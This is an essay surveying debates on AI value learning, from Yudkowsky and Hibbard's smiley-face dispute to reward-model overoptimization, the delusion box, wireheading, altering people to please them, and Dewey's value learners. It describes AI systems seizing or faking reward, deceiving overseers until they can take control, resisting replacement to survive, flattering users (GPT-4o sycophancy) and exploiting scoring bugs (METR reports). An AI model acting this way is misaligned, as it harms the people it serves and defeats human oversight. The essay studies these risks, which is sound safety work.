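A learner that considers only simple rules does far better. If a rule can either require a particular value for each attribute or leave it open, there are 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 rules, plus one that rejects every day. A fifth attribute with two values, such as water temperature, raises the total to 325. If each label rules out about half of the remaining rules, nine labels are enough to find the right one, because 2⁹ is 512. However, this learner can never arrive at a rule outside its list, such as "sunny or warm". Researchers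 call this built-in preference for some rules an inductive bias, and by Yudkowsky's count it excludes nearly all of the possible rules, leaving few for the examples to rule out.

*Magical Categories* applies the same count to pictures. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, each either on or off. That makes 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. An enormous number of concepts will fit the labels no matter how many photographs the designers label.

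The count proves that every learner needs a bias, but not that a machine's bias will be bad. It applies equally to a small child learning what a smile is, and children manage to learn it. To get from the count to molecular smiley faces, Yudkowsky needs the further premise that the machine's bias will differ from ours in some way that matters.

### Smiles, cats and molecular smiley faces

He argued for that premise with an imaginary training set. The designers label three smiles as positive examples, and several frowns, two cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. The machine later becomes a superintelligence and encounters things that nobody labelled, including a fourth smile, some galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces. At least two concepts fit all the labelled examples.

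| Item | Label in training | Concept: a person smiling | Concept: anything shaped like a smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles 1 to 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frowns, cats, boat, car | No | No | No |
| Smile 4 | None | Yes | Yes |
| Molecular smiley face | None | No | Yes |

The data do not determine which concept is right, because that depends on what the designers want. In a letter to Hibbard, Yudkowsky illustrated this by reversing the tank story. Someone who wanted a weather detector could have used the same photographs with the same labels, and been dismayed when a slightly different learning algorithm produced a network that detected tanks.

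Showing the machine molecular smiley faces labeled as negative examples would teach it to exclude them, but Yudkowsky argued that people cannot list all such cases in advance because they do not notice how much their own purposes shape a category. Hibbard rejects the molecular smiley face at once because he knows what he wants his machine to do. Someone sorting artworks, for a different purpose, would say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, even though her smile is only paint.

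Some borderline cases are harder than this because the people who would have to label them have not made up their minds. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over her life support. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was in her condition, so the considerations that bear on her case would not have affected how anyone labeled the pictures. Cases like hers extend the mislearning objection beyond the smiley-face example, because no amount of care with the training data would resolve them.

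The objection also assumes that the machine passes quickly from harmless to unstoppable. While it is too weak to make molecular smiley faces, nobody sees it go wrong, so nobody corrects it. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that once it can make them, it is too late, because the vast number of smiley faces outweighs the programmers' frantic frowns. But if the machine's power grew slowly, its first small batch of smiley faces would be a useful warning.

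### When the machine learns the right concept

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky grants, for the sake of argument, that the machine learns the concept correctly, so that it covers every facial expression Hibbard would call a smile and no others. In this scenario, while the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it seems to work. Once it has its own nanotechnology, it takes people's faces, wires them into permanent smiles and makes copies.

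A reader commenting on the essay raised a further problem with the early stage. If the machine values the number of smiles, the few its programmers can supply matter little compared with the number it could produce later. Its main reason to behave well would then be to avoid making the programmers suspicious, so good behaviour in testing would be poor evidence about its goal.

The failure in this scenario comes from Hibbard's choice of an outward sign of happiness as the goal, not from a classification error. The sign accompanies happiness only as long as nobody has both a reason and the means to produce the sign alone. The objection therefore has less force against a goal such as long-term life satisfaction, which Hibbard had adopted by 2005. A machine that produced real life satisfaction on a large scale would be doing roughly what he intended, though it might do so by altering people.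 But it would still have to recognize satisfaction by some outward sign, so both objections would apply again.

### Hibbard's replies in June 2006

Hibbard replied to Yudkowsky's draft on 5 June 2006. He said he had never suggested that designers should use neural networks like the Army's. He argued that by the time people could build a superintelligence, they could also build recognizers more accurate than any human, which a molecular smiley face would not fool. He also said Yudkowsky should be criticizing the 2004 design, in which the recognizer keeps learning.

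Yudkowsky considered the complaint about neural networks an evasion. He wrote that the difficulty applies to all learning from labelled examples, and that Hibbard had not shown any algorithm that escapes it. Hibbard replied that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem, not an algorithm. He used the term broadly enough to include even evolution and the scientific method, so the failure of one algorithm proves little. Yudkowsky was right that every learner faces the gap between examples and concept, but he went too far in claiming that a neural network the size of a planet would have failed on the tanks in the same way. By his own account, the result depends on how the learner generalizes, and a different network might generalize differently.

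The complaint about accuracy led to most of the argument. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky answered that telling two images apart is trivial, since a program need only check whether their pixels are equal. The important issue is which image the machine counts as good, and nothing in an image determines that.

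The 2001 design contains no such contradiction, because its recognizer comes from a simpler machine than the one that acts. The capable machine may understand that dolls are not people, but it still gets reward from dolls if its recognizer accepts them.

Hibbard gave a better version of this reply on 15 June, when he accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion that he speak of classifying things as humans do rather than recognizing them accurately. He argued that people mostly agree about what a human is, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to agree with them if agreement is what reinforces its classifications. The consensus that a molecular smiley face is not a human is very clear. This answers the mislearning objection wherever a consensus exists and the machine's training reflects it, but it helps little with a case like Schiavo's. Hibbard also argued that human brains are reinforcement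 learners, so a superintelligent reinforcement learner would classify within the range of human opinion. That does not follow, because people also share the inductive biases of a human brain, which the machine might lack.

Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the 2001 and 2004 designs. If human agreement reinforces the definition of happiness, he wrote, then the machine can fill space with molecular loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" In the 2008 essay, the machine copies things that resemble programmers approving of hydrogen atoms, because hydrogen atoms are easy to make. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the 2004 design counts only the agreement of recognized humans. A loudspeaker has no influence unless the machine has already mistaken it for a person. If the recognizer starts out roughly right, people can keep correcting it, but only while they have some control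 over the machine, and Yudkowsky assumed they would soon lose it.

None of these replies answers the manufacture objection. Hibbard came closest when he asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger design, in which the machine models what gives each person long-term happiness, counts the dead as maximally unhappy and has no incentive to change the number of people. Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic and said it had no bearing on his criticism. He was right about mislearning, the subject of their argument, but the new design also changed what the machine would be trying to produce, so it deserved an answer.

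Hibbard did not claim certainty for the newer design. He told Yudkowsky that no proof of perpetual friendliness was possible, so "more likely" was about the best anyone could claim. He also said that he would intervene if someone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper.

### Goals that leave something out

In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues against Hibbard's design by describing outcomes along three dimensions: the number of human-shaped objects that seem to show positive emotion, their average size, and their average moral worth. In almost all of human experience, these objects have been people about two metres tall with full moral worth, so counting them has been a fair guide to how well things are going. Hibbard's goal includes only the count. The seventy kilograms of material in an adult would make 70,000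 one-gram figures, and if each of them set off the recognizer, together they would score 70,000 times as high as the adult. Soares predicts that the machine would fill the world with large numbers of cheap animatronics.

He draws an analogy with the theorem of linear programming that the best solution lies at a corner of the permitted region. Soares also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system optimizing a function of only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values. If a designer adds a rule that the emotions must come from real humans, the machine might drug people. If the designer forbids drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. Each rule excludes one solution, and the machine keeps searching for others. Existing programs already find solutions that nobody imagined. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an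 evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit, but it produced a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. Soares notes that Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw in his 2001 proposal.

Soares still thought learning the goal was more promising than writing it by hand, just as nobody writes a rule by hand for recognizing cats in video. But his learner has to rate outcomes instead of pictures. It builds a causal model of the world, predicts the outcomes of its actions, and learns from labelled data how good each one is. If the data contain happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones, the simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things that proclaim their happiness are valuable. The people assembling the data may well not think to include a low-rated doll that proclaims its happiness, which would count against that rule.

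He therefore wanted a machine that notices when its data contain little information about some feature of an outcome, and asks its programmers about it. This was sensible, but nobody knew how to do it. A machine might spend weeks asking about wind patterns and elevation, and its programmers might lose interest before it asked whether brains are necessary. To ask the important questions early, it would already need to know which features people are likely to care about.

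Soares describes another difficulty with a machine that is supposed to make diamond. Its programmers label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Later the machine adopts a better physics, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. Its rating procedure finds no atoms in the new model, so it rates nearly every outcome the same. The machine then acts on the tiny remaining chance that the old physics was right. Happiness is more vulnerable to this problem than diamond is, because nobody can yet define happiness in terms of any physics.

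### What language models changed

*Magical Categories* compares Hibbard's plan to trying to make a chess player by showing a neural network winning and losing sequences of moves. Yudkowsky wrote that people in the 1950s thought AI might be that simple, and it turned out not to be. The comparison holds up poorly now, because a neural network has since largely learned the intricate category of a good move in Go. In 2016 DeepMind described a network within its Go program AlphaGo that had learned to predict experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. Without any search, the network won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a strong program that ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

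Large language models raised the same question about values. In March 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope published a long list of objections to Yudkowsky's views. He argued that practical training reaches only a small and fairly human-like part of the space of possible minds, and that the data affect the result more than the details of the learning method do. If Pope is right, the number of possible concepts matters much less than Yudkowsky supposed, because a machine that learns from human data will tend to form concepts that cover roughly the same things as people's do.

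That October, Matthew Barnett addressed the older argument in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*. He claimed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could judge whether an outcome was good about as well as an ordinary person. Developers therefore had something close to a usable function for scoring outcomes before anyone had built a superintelligence. Barnett claimed that people at the Institute had expected such a function to be much harder to obtain, not that they had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand humans. He also did not claim that having the function solved the whole problem.

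Yudkowsky answered that getting human values into a machine's predictions is different from getting them into its preferences, and that he had always meant the preferences. His earlier writing partly supports him. In 2006 he had agreed that a superintelligence could tell smiley faces from human smiles. In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he retold the smiley-face story and added that cognitive power alone does not prevent that ending. But he also wrote in the 2008 essay that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", meaning that training data cannot fully convey the boundaries of a category such as "good". Evidence that training conveys those boundaries better than he expected counts against that part of the essay.

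A language model that can discuss ethics need not be benevolent, because knowing a value is different from pursuing it. This distinction is a weaker reply to Barnett, who argued that much better recognizers had arrived. Hibbard's plan made a recognizer's output the powerful machine's goal, so a designer who follows it has at least tried to turn knowledge into a goal. Training may still fail to give the machine that goal. If it succeeds, the recognizer has to stay accurate while a powerful machine searches for whatever scores highest on it, which is much harder than judging the ordinary cases that people put to a chatbot.

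### Searching for high scores

Developers of language models already run a mild version of this test. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is broadly the design Hibbard proposed in 2001, with approval in place of happiness.

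In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens as answers are optimized harder against a reward model. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences, and then optimized answers against the smaller models. As optimization continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold model's scores rose at first and later fell.

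The simplest way to optimize is to generate *n* answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far this moves the answers from the language model's usual ones by a distance *d*, where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The change in the gold score closely followed the formula

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at *d* = α/β. To take made-up values, let α be 1 and β be 0.25. The best answers then come from choosing among about 150, where *d* is 2. Choosing among about 24 million brings *d* to 4 and wipes out the whole gain, though the reward model rates those answers more highly than ever.

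The mislearning objection predicts this pattern. The two models score ordinary answers similarly, but a hard search finds answers that they score differently. Larger reward models reached a higher gold score before it declined, so the quality of the recognizer does matter, as Hibbard said. The experiment's failures are bad pieces of text, which are far less serious than a galaxy of smiley faces, and the gold model is also a learned model with faults.

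A later experiment bears on Hibbard's 2004 design. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi alternated between optimizing a language model and retraining its reward model on fresh judgements of the language model's latest answers. They used AlpacaFarm, a test environment that simulates human preferences. Over-optimization tended to shrink from round to round as the reward model came closer to the simulated preferences, although the gains got smaller. Restarting each round from the original language model was reliable but limited how far the optimization could go, while models started from other points often failed to recover from early over-optimization. So a recognizer that keeps learning does help, as Hibbard expected, but the most reliable procedure required discarding the optimized model each round, which the builders of a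 superintelligence might not be able to do.

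## Reward tampering, self-delusion and altering people to please them

Retraining a recognizer corrects its mistakes, but a machine can get reward in ways its designers never intended even when the recognizer makes no mistakes. For example, suppose a household robot looks after an old man. Its camera and microphone pick up his face and voice, and a recognizer turns them into a number between 0 and 1, which the robot receives as its reward. The designers expect it to cook for him, keep him company and call the doctor when he is ill.

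The robot could instead take control of the reward signal by writing a 1 into the memory that holds the reward. It could falsify its own observations by feeding its camera a recording of the man laughing. Or it could alter the man with a drug or brain surgery so that almost anything delights him.

| What the robot does | Is the man happy? | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Seizes the reward signal | Not necessarily | A signal it cannot reach |
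| Falsifies its observations | Not necessarily | Sensors it cannot interfere with |
| Alters the man | Yes, by every sign the designers chose | Neither of these, nor a perfect recognizer |

Write the man's happiness as S(*c*, *p*), where *c* stands for his circumstances and *p* for what he is like, including his tastes, his hopes and his brain. The designers assumed that the robot would look for the best *c* and leave *p* alone. But the robot can change both, and if *p*₀ is the man as he is now, then

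max over *c* and *p* of S(*c*, *p*) ≥ max over *c* of S(*c*, *p*₀)

because adding options never makes the best option worse. A better recognizer measures S more accurately and a secure signal delivers the measurement faithfully, but neither takes *p* out of the robot's hands. If good meals and company can raise the man's happiness to 0.7 and an operation can raise it to 0.95, an honest reading gives the robot a reason to operate.

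The word "wireheading" comes from experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the pleasure centres of their own brains. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls altering people another form of wireheading and gives the example of an AI that performs brain surgery on the person it works for. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the word more narrowly, for tampering with the program that computes the reward, and calls influencing how people train that program "feedback tampering". The narrower usage helps a designer more, because protecting the program does not protect the people.

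### Dewey's case against reward maximization

Designers who use reinforcement learning set up a machine to receive reward when something they want happens. The machine then brings about what they want, but only as a means to reward. Dewey objects in *Learning What to Value* that the machine will serve people only while that is the best way to get reward.

This makes a more intelligent machine harder to use. A weak household robot has to cook well, because it knows no other way to increase its reward. A more capable one can find its own reward memory, deceive its owner or take control of the people who maintain it. The designers' arrangement keeps working only if honest service earns more reward than every alternative the machine can discover. Greater intelligence adds alternatives, so the designers have to foresee more of them.

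Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI, the ideal reward maximizer, had already discussed the possibility that it would manipulate or threaten the people who give it rewards. The wiki entry *Delusion Box* credits Yudkowsky with an earlier argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) still thought that AIXI would probably not "take drugs", though he described the behaviour of such an agent in society as essentially unexplored.

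Dewey's argument applies directly to AIXI, but less directly to a program trained with rewards, which may simply have acquired habits that earned reward in the past. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accepts that a simple learner may only associate high reward with doing what people want, but argues that one with a strong understanding of the world may also work out that tampering would bring the maximum reward at every step, forever. Whether it would then want to tamper depends on what training has made it care about, and Dewey's argument does not settle that.

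Hibbard accepted the criticism of reward maximizers before he withdrew his own proposal. In an April 2012 letter to Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, he wrote that papers at the 2011 AGI conference had demonstrated problems with reinforcement learning (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012, *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*). He explained that he had informally used "reinforcement learning" for any agent that maximizes a discounted sum of future utility. He thought a utility function that was not a reward from the environment could avoid the problems.

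### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave a Hutter-style agent a device called a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a short program to the box. The world returns an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the program leaves every observation unchanged, but the agent can replace that program with any other.

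For a reinforcement learner, the reward is part of the observation, so the box lets the agent both seize the reward signal and falsify what it sees. The agent can set the box to replace every reward with 1, the highest possible, and leave everything else unchanged.

The agent does not know for certain that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box, and let *r* be the average reward it expects per step if the box exists but it earns its rewards honestly. Using the box is worth at least *P* × 1 per step, even if the attempt earns nothing in worlds without a box. Honest work is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*) × 1, even if it earns the maximum in those worlds. The agent will therefore use the box once

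*P* > *Pr* + 1 − *P*, which is the same as *P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

Suppose honest work brings 0.6 per step. The threshold is then 1/1.4, or about 0.71. An agent that gives the box a probability of 0.8 values it at 0.8 or more and honest work at 0.68 or less, so it uses the box.

| Honest reward *r* | The box wins once *P* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 |

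Rewarding the agent more for honest work raises the threshold, but the threshold stays below 1 as long as honest work brings less than the maximum reward. The calculation also favours honesty. For example, if honest work brings 0.6 whether or not the box exists, the agent switches once *P* exceeds 0.6.

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and Hibbard points out that these arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. The main gap is that they assume the agent has already explored enough to become as confident about the delusion box as they require. An agent that stopped exploring early might never find the box. Limited exploration is a weak safeguard, though, because designers who want a capable machine will want it to explore.

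They also considered agents with no reward signal. A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If reaching the goal takes ten steps but the box can produce the required observations in three, their formula implies that the agent uses the box once *P* exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128, so a suspicion of less than one per cent is enough.

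A prediction-seeking agent, which gets utility for predicting its next observation, programs the box to show it something predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It gets utility for ruling out possible worlds, and it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that this kind of agent might be the most suitable for AGI. Hibbard objected that its utility function was very specialized, whereas people will want machines for many purposes. A machine that values only knowledge would also have no reason to spare people if it could learn more by experimenting on them.

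Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile by its own standard. Ring and Orseau note that such a program would use the box too, because it could prove that doing so raises its utility.

### Why a deluded machine may still be dangerous

A rat that presses a bar for reward until it starves harms only itself, but Ring and Orseau argued that a machine fixated on its own reward would not be harmless. Their argument drops the assumption that nothing can happen to the agent and puts the agent's program inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it.

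In Ring and Orseau's simplest case, the reinforcement learner can be replaced only by a "simpleton" that always makes the box output 0. The original program sets the reward to 1 at every step, so the reward is 1 for exactly as long as that program remains in place. Maximizing reward therefore means preserving the program, and a reinforcement learner with complete knowledge of its environment behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival. They thought that an agent still learning about its environment would behave similarly, and identically in the limit.

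Such an agent still needs to know about its surroundings. Ring and Orseau compared its use of the box with human drug use but noted that the agent can still reason and receive information. This weakens Hutter's comparison with drugs, because a person may refuse drugs for fear of what they do to the mind. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are closer to human drug users because they blind themselves by replacing their observations. Before doing that, a goal-seeking agent might try to make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

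*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* extends the argument to society. A computer needs electricity and spare parts, so a machine that maximises its reward indefinitely has a reason to control the people and infrastructure that supply them. Until it can take control safely, it may serve people to deceive them. The paper calls this scenario speculative, but a simple calculation shows the incentive. If the machine expects a reward of 1 at each of the next million steps, a one per cent chance of immediate shutdown lowers its expected total by 10,000. Once it controls its own reward, making people happy adds no reward to offset that loss.

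### Pleasure centres and lasting well-being

Hibbard's critics warned that his AI might alter people to please them, years before he accepted this as his error. In 2003, Yudkowsky argued against him using the example of an imagined happiness drug. In June 2006, Robin Lee Powell put the objection more directly on the SL4 list, writing that even the machine in Hibbard's stronger design would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. He also mentioned *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel about an all-powerful computer.

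Hibbard answered that some happiness is not drug-induced ecstasy. He relied on psychologists' distinction between hedonic well-being, or pleasure, and eudaimonic well-being, or living a full and meaningful life. Most people would not say that someone with a permanently stimulated pleasure centre had long-term life satisfaction. To judge this, they look for physical and social activity, love, meaningful work and intelligent conversation, and Hibbard expected the machine to learn to do the same.

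This is a good answer to the crudest form of the objection. A recognizer that takes account of how people live would give a low score to someone lying motionless with a wire in their head. But Powell had already suggested that the machine could stimulate "satisfaction centers" instead, and Hibbard's answer does not address that. Suppose a woman longs to compose music but has little talent for it. The machine could spend years teaching her, or it could remove the longing and leave her content with her garden. Afterwards she has friends, work she enjoys and plenty to talk about, so she shows every sign on Hibbard's list.

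Powell said he would not do such things to people because he cared about what they said they wanted, while Hibbard's machine would pursue only their happiness. Hibbard replied that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions. After the operation, however, the composer says she is glad she had it. What she said beforehand would count against the operation, but the machine's reward depends on what she expresses afterwards.

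Hibbard's other protection against shallow pleasure, in his 2005 paper, was to give heavy weight to the long term. This works against a drug that wears off and leaves misery behind, but it makes matters worse when the alteration is permanent. Suppose an operation lowers happiness by 5 units today and raises it by 0.1 on every later day. A machine that halves the weight with each further day scores the operation at 0.1 − 5 = −4.9 and rejects it. One that cuts the weight by one per cent a day scores it at 9.9 − 5 = +4.9 and goes ahead.

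### Hibbard's retraction

Hibbard (2012) conceded the point in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, a note dated that September. He wrote that the AI would maximize its reinforcement by modifying people so that it could more easily give them long-term life satisfaction. He treated this as an example of the general problem with reinforcement learning that Hutter and Dewey had described, and did not mention Powell.

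Despite its title, the note withdraws the 2004 and 2008 versions as well as the 2001 column. It thus concedes that neither relearning nor the change from happiness to life satisfaction had removed the error. Relearning may even add to the error. In the 2004 design, the machine's recognizer learns from the agreement of the humans it recognizes, and it would still learn from people the machine had altered, because they are still human. The machine could therefore alter people to agree that they are happy, which would be feedback tampering.

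Hibbard repeated that the argument about tiny smiling faces was mistaken and said that his admission of the "true error" made it moot. In a footnote, Soares cites Hibbard's note as acknowledging that his machine would manufacture cheap animatronics, but Hibbard does not say this in the note.

Hibbard was right that altering people is the more fundamental objection, because it applies even if the machine's concept of a human is correct. The smiley-face argument is moot as a reason to reject a design he had already withdrawn. But whether a machine can learn a human category well enough to act on it remains a question for every later proposal that relies on learned categories, including Hibbard's own.

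He said that a new paper superseded the old idea. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012) found the same problem in a machine that calculates its utility from a model of the world instead of receiving a reward. Such a machine may have no reason to deceive itself, but it would still be "motivated to modify" people's values to make them easier to satisfy. An accurate model does not prevent this, because the altered people really would be satisfied. Hibbard's remedy was to judge the future by the values of the people who exist when the machine starts, which also guards against a machine that creates new people who are easier to please.

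### When changed preferences should count

A machine that ignored every change in what people want would soon serve them badly. People change their minds as they grow up, learn new skills, fall in love or recover from depression, and they are often glad of it. In his exchange with Muehlhauser, Hibbard said that one obstacle to deriving a utility function from human values is that preferences vary with experience, and he gave the example that "propaganda works".

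Someone who judges changes by their present preferences will rightly avoid addiction. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) explains that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he foresees that he would stop valuing his health and his relations with his wife. He values these things now, so he considers ceasing to care about them part of the harm. The same reasoning protects the composer, who wants to write music and wants to keep that desire.

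Relying on people's present preferences works less well for changes that they can appreciate only afterwards. An eight-year-old who judged adult life by his present preferences might refuse to give up his toys for it. Present preferences also include cruel ones. Hibbard told Muehlhauser that some groups wish to subjugate or exterminate others, and that designers might need "semantic surgery" to filter such wishes out of the machine's utility function. He said he meant surgery on the values the machine uses, not on the people who hold them. But such filtering departs from taking people's present values as they are.

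Later approval is no better as a test, because an effective alteration also produces approval. Requiring approval both before and after would rule out the operation on the composer and allow a depression treatment the patient had requested, but the machine could still win consent by persuasion. Soares notes that designers cannot forbid a machine to affect the people it learns from, since every question it asks affects them in some way. He also warns that a superintelligent search for persuasive moral arguments might turn up ones that cause psychotic breakdowns or religious conversions.

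How a preference changed therefore matters as much as whether the person approves. A teacher and an advertiser both change what people want, but the advertiser is paid for the change itself. A machine whose score rises whenever people become easier to please has the same incentive as the advertiser, even if its measurements are accurate. Designers can reasonably count a new preference if the person formed it with accurate information and the machine had nothing to gain from the change. Nobody in this debate had a formal test for either condition.

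### Flattery and gamed scorers in 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI attributed this partly to a new training reward that drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Flattery earned approval without giving people what the designers meant approval to measure. The model need not have planned this, since training strengthens whatever behaviour people rate highly. The ratings were real and came from the right people, so the result can't be explained by a faulty recognizer or a hijacked signal.

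Other models acted on the scorer itself. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, reported in June 2025 that recent models had obtained impossibly high scores on some programming tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's set-up. When asked, the models showed they understood that users did not want this.

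## Dewey's value learners: uncertainty over utility functions

Dewey wanted an agent that serves people's goals for their own sake and not as a means to reward. In *Learning What to Value*, he first replaced the reward in the agent's formula with a fixed goal. He then replaced that goal with a pool of candidate goals, which the agent weighs against one another as evidence comes in.

### Scoring whole histories

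A reward maximizer compares actions by imagining complete histories. A complete history *h′* lists everything the agent does and observes up to some final step *m*. The agent adds up the rewards in each complete history and averages the totals:

value of *a* = Σ P(*h′* | *ha*) · (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₘ)

Here *h* is the history so far, *a* is the action being considered, and *r*ₜ to *r*ₘ are the rewards still to come. The sum runs over every complete history *h′* that could follow, and P(*h′* | *ha*) is the probability of *h′* if the agent takes action *a* now and chooses well afterwards.

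Dewey's first change was to replace the rewards with a utility function *u*, which the designers write and which scores the complete history:

value of *a* = Σ P(*h′* | *ha*) · *u*(*h′*)

He called this agent an observation-utility maximizer. Its observations no longer include a special number for it to increase. The designers of a chess machine, for example, could define *u* to be 1 for histories in which the machine wins by legal moves and 0 for all others.

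Dewey argued that such an agent has no reason to rewrite its goal, because it would judge the change by its current goal. If the chess machine replaced *u* with a function that gives 1 to everything, the change would not help it win more games, so it has no value under the current *u*.

The formula also offers some protection against tampering with sensors, because a history includes the agent's actions as well as its observations. If the chess machine hangs a picture of a won game in front of its camera, it may see the same thing it would see after a real win. But the history also records that it hung the picture, and *u* can assign that history a value of 0. This protection depends on the designers having written a *u* that gives such histories low values. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which uses the delusion box, also maximizes a fixed function of its history, but that function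 depends only on the agent's observations.

All of this depends on *u*, because the framework can describe any computable agent. For any program that chooses an action after each history, we can define *u* as 1 for histories in which every action is the one the program would have chosen, and 0 for the rest. The agent that maximizes this *u* behaves exactly like the program, even if the program deceives itself. So an observation-utility maximizer can be safe or unsafe, and somebody still has to write down a good *u*.

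### A pool of possible goals

Dewey's second change was meant to relieve designers of that task. The agent receives a pool of utility functions and a rule that says how probable each one is, given a complete history:

value of *a* = Σ P(*h′* | *ha*) · Σᵤ P(*u* | *h′*) · *u*(*h′*)

The inner sum runs over the pool. P(*u* | *h′*) is the probability that *u* is the right utility function, given the agent's actions and observations in *h′*. The agent scores each history with every function in the pool and averages the scores, giving more weight to the functions the history supports.

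Suppose the pool contains two goals. The agent gives goal A a probability of 0.6 and goal B a probability of 0.4. It has time to achieve only one, which is worth 1 if it is the right goal and 0 otherwise. It can also ask its owner, who knows which goal is right, but asking reduces the value of the outcome by 0.1.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue A at once | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 | 0.6 |
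| Pursue B at once | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 | 0.4 |
| Ask, then pursue the goal the owner names | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 | 0.9 |

The agent asks, and would do so as long as asking lowered its utility by less than 0.4. It asks because it expects to act better once it knows the answer, so nobody had to program it to be curious about its goal.

This works because P(*u* | *h′*) depends on the complete history, including the answer. If the agent scored its future actions by its present probabilities, it would count a success at A as 0.6 and a success at B as 0.4, whatever the owner told it. Asking would then be worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.42, and the agent would go straight for A. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* makes the same point with a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. Its present values rate both places equally, so the drone sees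 no benefit in finding out where the customer is.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, named this mistake the naive "Cake or Death" problem, after an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. His agent is evenly split between valuing cake and valuing death, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it judges by its present values, asking which is right is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it kills three people without asking. If it judges by the values it will have after the answer, asking is worth 2. Armstrong thought this mistake was easy to make without noticing. In a footnote, he complained that Dewey's paper mixes the two ways of judging because its formula does not distinguish between worlds that look the same to the agent. This is harmless when the owner's answer is honest and appears in the history, but it matters when the agent can influence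 the answer.

### Objections from the forums

Dewey circulated a draft before the conference, and readers began arguing about it online in April 2011. In a Usenet thread about *Learning What to Value*, Curt Welch objected that Dewey's agents would need hardware to calculate the expected value. One part of the machine would produce a number, and another would pick actions to make that number large. Welch saw no difference between this and a reward maximizer. A sufficiently intelligent machine could modify the calculating hardware, so he thought Dewey's own case against reward applied to it.

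Hibbard made a similar objection mathematically. If an agent's reward is zero at every step except the last, and the last reward equals the utility of the history, then a reward maximizer behaves just like Dewey's agent. Dewey replied that a reward in this framework comes from the environment, as part of what the agent observes, so an agent whose designer defines the reward by a formula is no longer a reward maximizer.

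Dewey was right about the agent his formula describes. A chess program uses its scoring function to compare positions, and by the original function's standard it gains nothing if someone edits that function. But Welch's objection does apply to machines that learn by trial and error. If training strengthens whatever actions came before a high number, it can also strengthen interfering with the hardware that produces the number. Dewey's formula doesn't specify how to build a machine that plans the way he assumed.

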